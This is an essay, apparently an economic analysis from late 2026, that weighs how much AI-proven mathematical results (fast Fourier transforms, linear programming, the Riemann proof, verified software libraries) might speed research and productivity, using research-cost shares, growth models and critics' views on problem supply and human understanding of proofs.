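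According to Andreas Maier's *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims...* (2026), OpenAI proved in November that a Fourier transform of n measurements can be done in about n × √(log n) steps and that no method can do better, at least in the standard mathematical model of these calculations. With the same overhead as today's method, transforming a million measurements would take about 4.5 times fewer steps. Even then, a program that spends a fifth of its time on Fourier transforms would run only 1.18 times as fast, by Amdahl's law.

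Linear programming finds the best plan when costs and limits are simple sums, such as the cheapest way to supply 50 shops from six warehouses. Earlier methods with a guaranteed speed could need more arithmetic steps when the numbers in the problem had more digits. The new algorithm's maximum number of steps doesn't depend on how many digits the numbers have. This settles a major theoretical question, but working programs usually store every number with the same number of digits, and they already solve most problems much faster than the old guaranteed speeds.

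On the same day, OpenAI disproved the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which Kalai (2026) discusses in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*. Kalai had led an online collaboration that tried to settle it in 2010. The conjecture concerns the simplex method, a common way to solve linear programs by moving from corner to corner of a many-sided shape. OpenAI's result means the textbook version of this method can't be fast in every case. Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, thinks the result has limited practical relevance. The smallest counterexample has around 10^(10^19) dimensions, and real software uses tricks that the textbook version leaves out.

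Fortnow (2026), in *Another Step Towards Optiland*, is similarly sceptical about a new algorithm for satisfiability problems, which ask whether a long list of logical conditions can all hold at once. Fortnow predicts that the algorithm will never beat the method that working programs use now. Fortnow also struggles to name practical problems, apart from breaking codes, that people can't solve now but could if P equalled NP. If engineers already have good enough methods for most practical problems, better guarantees will add little to output.

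Code-breaking could bring the first large practical effects. Buterin lists a new quantum attack on one family of codes and a rumoured attack on another that could break some codes now in use, though at very high cost. Companies would then have to replace their encryption, which would be expensive and mostly restore the security they had before.

AI has helped with practical problems more directly by designing algorithms for them. Baek (2026), in *LLMs Can Design Near-Optimal OR Algorithms*, gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol one prompt for each of several kinds of problem, including how much stock to hold and which products to offer. The model matched or beat the best existing method on almost every test case, even when it wrote its algorithm before seeing the cases. Radar Digital's *GPT-6.2 Astra solves mathematical optimization challenges* (2026) describes a researcher's report that a newer model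 took 11 to 34 minutes to prove that known solutions to three open planning problems were the best possible. Such a proof lets people stop searching for a better plan but doesn't improve the one they have.

In October, Aaronson knew of no direct practical implications of any of the 372 results, but he had "no doubt" that mathematicians who understood the ideas could do new things with them, some of them practical. The histories of RSA encryption and compressed sensing support this, though over long periods. The prediction depends on someone first understanding the ideas, which AI has made both easier and harder.

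### How much faster would research go?

Benjamin Jones's model of research gives a rough estimate. If tasks that take a share m of the research budget become free, σ is 1/2, and the money saved moves to the remaining tasks, research becomes 1/(1 − m)² times as fast. The last column of the table assumes that productivity would otherwise grow by 1.2% a year, that all of this growth comes from research, and that the speed-up lasts.

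| Work that becomes free | Share of research cost | Research speed-up | Extra productivity after 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| University mathematics research | 0.12% | 1.002 | 0.1% |
| All theorem proving, on a generous count | 1% | 1.02 | 0.7% |
| Theorem proving and some mathematical modelling | 5% | 1.11 | 3.9% |
| Formal reasoning of every kind | 33% | 2.25 | 55% |

For even the 1% row to be right, spending on mathematics would have to be about eight times the official figure for universities, and unrecorded work probably can't fully explain that gap. To reach 5%, an economist has to include a lot of work that research budgets classify as engineering, statistics or physics.

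A share of one third is a much stronger assumption, since it amounts to half of all researchers' pay. The surveyed PhD students in computer systems, a field that involves much more formal reasoning than most, spent 21.5% of their time designing algorithms. Formal reasoning could plausibly account for half of researchers' pay only if it includes most programming, simulation and data analysis. Even doubling the speed of research requires a share of 29%.

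The value of σ has little effect on the narrow estimates but a large effect on the broad one. With a share of 1%, research speeds up by 1.4% at σ = 0.3 and by 3.1% at σ = 2/3. With a share of a third, it becomes 1.8 times as fast at σ = 0.3 and 3.4 times as fast at σ = 2/3.

Spending on mathematics could understate its importance, because anyone can use a published theorem for free. But for university mathematics to matter as much as an input that takes a third of the budget, its official share would have to understate its importance almost 300-fold. That may be true of all the mathematics since Euclid, but it is much harder to believe about the next few thousand theorems.

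#### Averaging across the economy

Formal reasoning matters far more in some industries than in others. Suppose it accounts for 70% of research costs in a tenth of the economy, such as software and finance, and 5% everywhere else, and that productivity has been growing by 1% a year in both parts. If formal reasoning becomes free, productivity growth rises to 11% a year in that tenth and 1.1% in the rest, so the average rises to 2.1%.

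The double bottleneck then lowers average growth, as spending shifts away from software and finance. With σ = 1/2 between the two parts and workers free to move, it drops to 1.8% after ten years and 1.4% after thirty. That is still a useful gain, but most of the economy has barely sped up.

Formal reasoning accounts for 11.5% of all research costs in this example. If it accounted for 11.5% in every industry, growth would rise only to 1.3% but wouldn't fall as spending shifted. Compared with that economy, the one with concentrated gains would grow faster for about 40 years, then more slowly. Forecasters who use one average share for the whole economy can therefore underestimate the early gains and overestimate the later ones.

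### Why superhuman mathematics might change little else

Hilton, an AI alignment researcher, predicted this kind of imbalance soon after AI systems reached gold-medal level at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. In the scenario described in *Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation* (Hilton, 2025), AI becomes vastly better than people at mathematics while it is still worse than them at most office jobs. World output is then growing by less than 10% a year, which could still involve very large changes.

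Hilton's main reason is that computers can check whether a proof is valid, so developers can train a model on huge numbers of problems and reward it automatically for correct answers. Nobody can score a business decision that way, because its results may take years to arrive and also depend on customers, rivals and luck. Hilton thought that gathering enough of this slow, expensive feedback could delay AI in other fields by two to five years or more.

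Hilton says that formal results aren't the main bottleneck in most experimental sciences. This is consistent with the growing backlog of untested hypotheses that many scientists report. Hilton expects automating mathematics to have the largest effects in cryptography, software verification and programming languages, followed by areas such as experimental physics and computational chemistry.

AI has advanced faster in mathematics than Hilton expected. The essay predicted vastly superhuman AI in four to eight years, defined as a system that could prove within hours almost anything a human mathematician could prove in ten years. AI may not have reached that standard, but *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) already describes it as superhuman at finding solutions to open problems. As Hilton's argument predicts, there has so far been no comparable jump in the experimental sciences.

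The forecast also leaves out the possibility that AI speeds up AI research. This makes it less useful for predicting the next few years, since METR has evidence that AI is already speeding up Anthropic's research. If the faster progress continues, the gap between mathematics and other work could close sooner than Hilton's reasoning about training data suggests.

#### A stock of problems runs out

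Davies (2026), in *mathematics and compounding*, objects that a one-time gain isn't compound growth. If AI replaces every lawyer by 2030, it can't replace them again in 2031. Similarly, AI might soon solve nearly all the problems that mathematicians now find interesting. Progress would then slow to the speed at which people can find new problems, which Davies considers the hardest part of mathematics.

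Suppose there are 4,000 good open problems, and mathematicians pose 200 new ones and solve 200 old ones each year. If AI clears the whole list in two years, including the new problems, it solves 2,200 a year, 11 times the old rate. From the third year on, it can solve only the 200 new ones posed each year. Progress returns to its old rate with 4,000 extra theorems proved, which economists would call a level effect.

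Many problems remain unsolved, since OpenAI's model failed on about nine in ten of those it received. Solutions also tend to raise new questions. Kasirzadeh (2026), in *A New Dawn For Mathematical Progress*, contrasts a "checklist" model, in which progress means solving a list of famous problems, with an open-ended model, in which people keep deciding what is worth knowing. In the open-ended model, the supply of problems could grow along with the ability to solve them.

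Davies's argument is strongest for pure mathematics. In engineering and science, the list of mathematical questions keeps growing, because every new aircraft, drug trial or chip adds its own. Automated answers would keep speeding up the work as long as there were new designs to test. Davies makes an exception for mathematics with a specific use that people can verify in the real world. But mathematics' share of the work would still limit the gain, as in the table.

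### Could cheap proof create new industries?

The estimates in the table are based on current spending on mathematics, so they leave out uses that proofs have been too expensive for. A commenter on Hilton's essay suggests that some industries build and test prototypes only because hiring a mathematician would take longer and cost more. If such an industry could state its problem precisely, it might try dozens of designs a day for $1,000 instead of one every six months for $50,000. The commenter couldn't name one but thought there was a decent chance that some exist.

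Software verification is the best test so far. Programmers normally test software on a sample of inputs, whereas a proof can cover every possible input. Such proofs have been too expensive for most software. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years, or about $4 million at $200,000 per person-year. In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, sometimes after fixing bugs it had found (*LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*).

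Few organisations would have paid people to write all these proofs, so the project is good evidence that cheap proof creates new work. However, the proofs cover only part of what makes software safe. For one library, Claude proved that certain test programs can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size, but this doesn't rule out errors on larger inputs or other kinds of mistakes.

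The need for safer software is also clear. Some flaws let a stranger break into business systems over the internet without a login. Saxe (2026), in *Solutions to the vulnpocalypse are here*, reports that people published about 126 of these a quarter in 2025 and 617 between July and September 2026. AI has made flaws much easier to find, so security now depends heavily on how fast companies fix them. The largest technology companies have prevented mass attacks by spending hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Proofs could help everyone else by ruling out whole classes of flaws in advance.

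In the O-ring model, proving that software libraries have no serious flaws could be worth far more than the proofs cost. If a program uses 100 libraries, each with a 99.9% chance of having no serious flaw, the program has nearly a 10% chance of containing one. If proofs remove the risk from 90 of the libraries, that chance falls to about 1%. A hospital or power company might then automate something it had considered too risky.

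Even infinitely productive software would raise output by only about 2% at σ = 1/2 if no workers moved. Verification would have a much larger effect only if it made new products possible, as cheap calculation eventually did. Evidence of this would be companies paying more for verified software, suffering fewer attacks or using software where they didn't trust it before. We can't tell whether it is happening from the number of verified libraries.

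### Simulation, programming and AI research

Mathematics could also speed up research by making some experiments unnecessary. If formal reasoning takes a third of a research budget and experiments take half, making the reasoning free makes research 2.25 times as fast. If better simulations then replace half of the experiments at no cost, five twelfths of the original work remains, and research goes 5.8 times as fast. Even if formal reasoning takes only 5% of the budget, making it free and replacing half of the experiments would double the speed.

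Faster algorithms could contribute to this. Large simulations and AI models spend much of their time multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. The schoolbook method takes about n³ steps for n-by-n tables. One of OpenAI's October algorithms takes about n^2.25, so for tables with 10,000 rows it would need roughly a thousand times fewer steps, before counting overhead. Buterin places it in a group of algorithms that are mostly "galactic", meaning they are faster only on inputs too large to occur in practice. A version that worked at practical sizes would immediately make computing much cheaper.

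Theorems alone won't make simulations accurate, though. In September 2026 OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for moving fluids always have smooth solutions, but aircraft engineers had managed without an answer. They learn whether a simulation is good enough by comparing it with experiments. The supply of measurements and AI's skill at choosing models and writing code therefore matter more for simulation than AI's skill at proof.

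#### Does mathematical skill carry over?

The strongest case for large gains is that AI systems good enough to prove the Riemann hypothesis will soon be excellent at other intellectual work. Gans (2026), in *OpenAI drops a bomb on maths*, expects nearly every knowledge worker to face a similar disruption "over the next year or so". If so, the relevant share of GDP is the roughly a third that goes to all cognitive work, rather than the part that goes to mathematics.

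Mathematical skill is most likely to carry over to programming. A commenter on Hilton's essay points to the Curry–Howard correspondence, under which every proof in certain logical systems is also a program. A machine that could construct any proof in such a system could therefore write any precisely specified program. But most programmers don't receive precise specifications, and much of their work is finding out what the customer wants.

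Another commenter argues that AI that is good at any task that is easy to check could automate much of the engineering in AI research, and that fully automating this engineering might make AI progress about three times as fast. The effect on growth would come from better AI rather than from new theorems. A shortage of computing power for experiments could still limit the gain.

Hilton thinks it's quite possible that mathematical reasoning helps with other tasks but doubts that the effect will stay large. The best human mathematicians rely on specialised intuition that doesn't make them outstanding managers or biologists, and machine-learning systems have generally been worse than people at applying skills in new areas.

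The same general-purpose models now do well at several kinds of formal work. Romero recounts how OpenAI's publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol proved a 50-year-old conjecture about networks in an hour in July, and Baek used a version of the same model to design business algorithms. This is weaker evidence than it seems that training in mathematics improves other work, because OpenAI also trained the model on code and many other subjects. A company could test for this effect by training two otherwise identical models, giving only one extra mathematics, and comparing them on programming, laboratory planning and office work.

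A growth forecaster may not need to know which explanation is right for mathematics and programming. If companies can train a model to be superhuman at both, both kinds of work get cheaper whether or not one skill helps the other. The distinction matters for work that is hard to check, because training on it directly will be slow and rapid progress would depend much more on skills carrying over from other work.

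### Who chooses the problems and understands the proofs?

Bessis quotes the mathematician Bill Thurston, who wrote that the product of mathematics is "clarity and understanding", not theorems by themselves. AI can now find a correct proof from which nobody learns anything.

The Riemann proof is an extreme example. According to *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics* (Romero, 2026), Alpöge's attempt at a human-readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages, which Alpöge called an "unreadable travesty of slop". Reading it at 20 pages a day, 250 days a year, would take 50 years. The 722 October manuscripts are much more manageable. If each took an expert a month to understand, the total would be 60 years of work, but many experts could divide it among themselves.

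Suppose a mathematician spends half the day on proofs, a quarter on choosing questions and definitions, and a quarter on understanding other people's work. If machines do the proofs and this takes no time, the mathematician can get through twice as much work in a day. But if machine-made proofs take twice as long to understand as human work, the speed-up falls to 1.33 times. If they take three times as long, there is no speed-up.

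Early reactions suggest that understanding has become harder. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked for years towards a proof of the unique games conjecture, which concerns how well computers can find approximate solutions to hard problems. Aaronson, who is married to Moshkovitz, quotes her as saying that OpenAI's proof was so badly written that nobody could read it without AI help. When she asked OpenAI's Astra model about a central part of the argument, it helped by assembling an answer from claims scattered throughout the paper.

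Mathematicians are also adopting AI quickly. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that the share of mathematics preprints acknowledging AI use rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August, and that 6% of the August preprints credit AI with a substantial research contribution. These figures show that AI has become part of ordinary research, but they don't measure whether mathematicians understand more than before.

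There is less evidence that AI can choose good problems. Romero reports that in August the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said Astra wasn't building new branches of mathematics or posing interesting conjectures. The mathematician Peter Scholze, quoted by Bessis, thinks people can't find the right definitions by pure thought and need problems to see where a concept is missing. If that is true of machines too, solving many problems could eventually help them develop concepts. The unique games proof contains what Moshkovitz described as a completely new and bizarre code, so AI can at least invent unfamiliar tools for a problem someone else has posed.

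Whether human understanding limits growth depends on how people use the proofs. A verified software library is just as safe if nobody has read its proof. An engineer who wants to apply the idea behind a proof to a new material needs someone to understand the idea, but an AI system could do that. Aaronson raises this possibility while arguing that people should keep human understanding at the centre of mathematics. If AI systems could understand one another's ideas and apply them reliably, the bottleneck would move to building and testing the results.

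People would still have to check that machines had proved the right thing. When Leech and colleagues wrote in October, nobody had confirmed that the Lean versions of OpenAI's problems matched the original questions. Checking this is fairly easy for the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians can state in a few lines. It is much harder for a bank's payment system, where a full specification might run to hundreds of pages and users may disagree about what the software should do.
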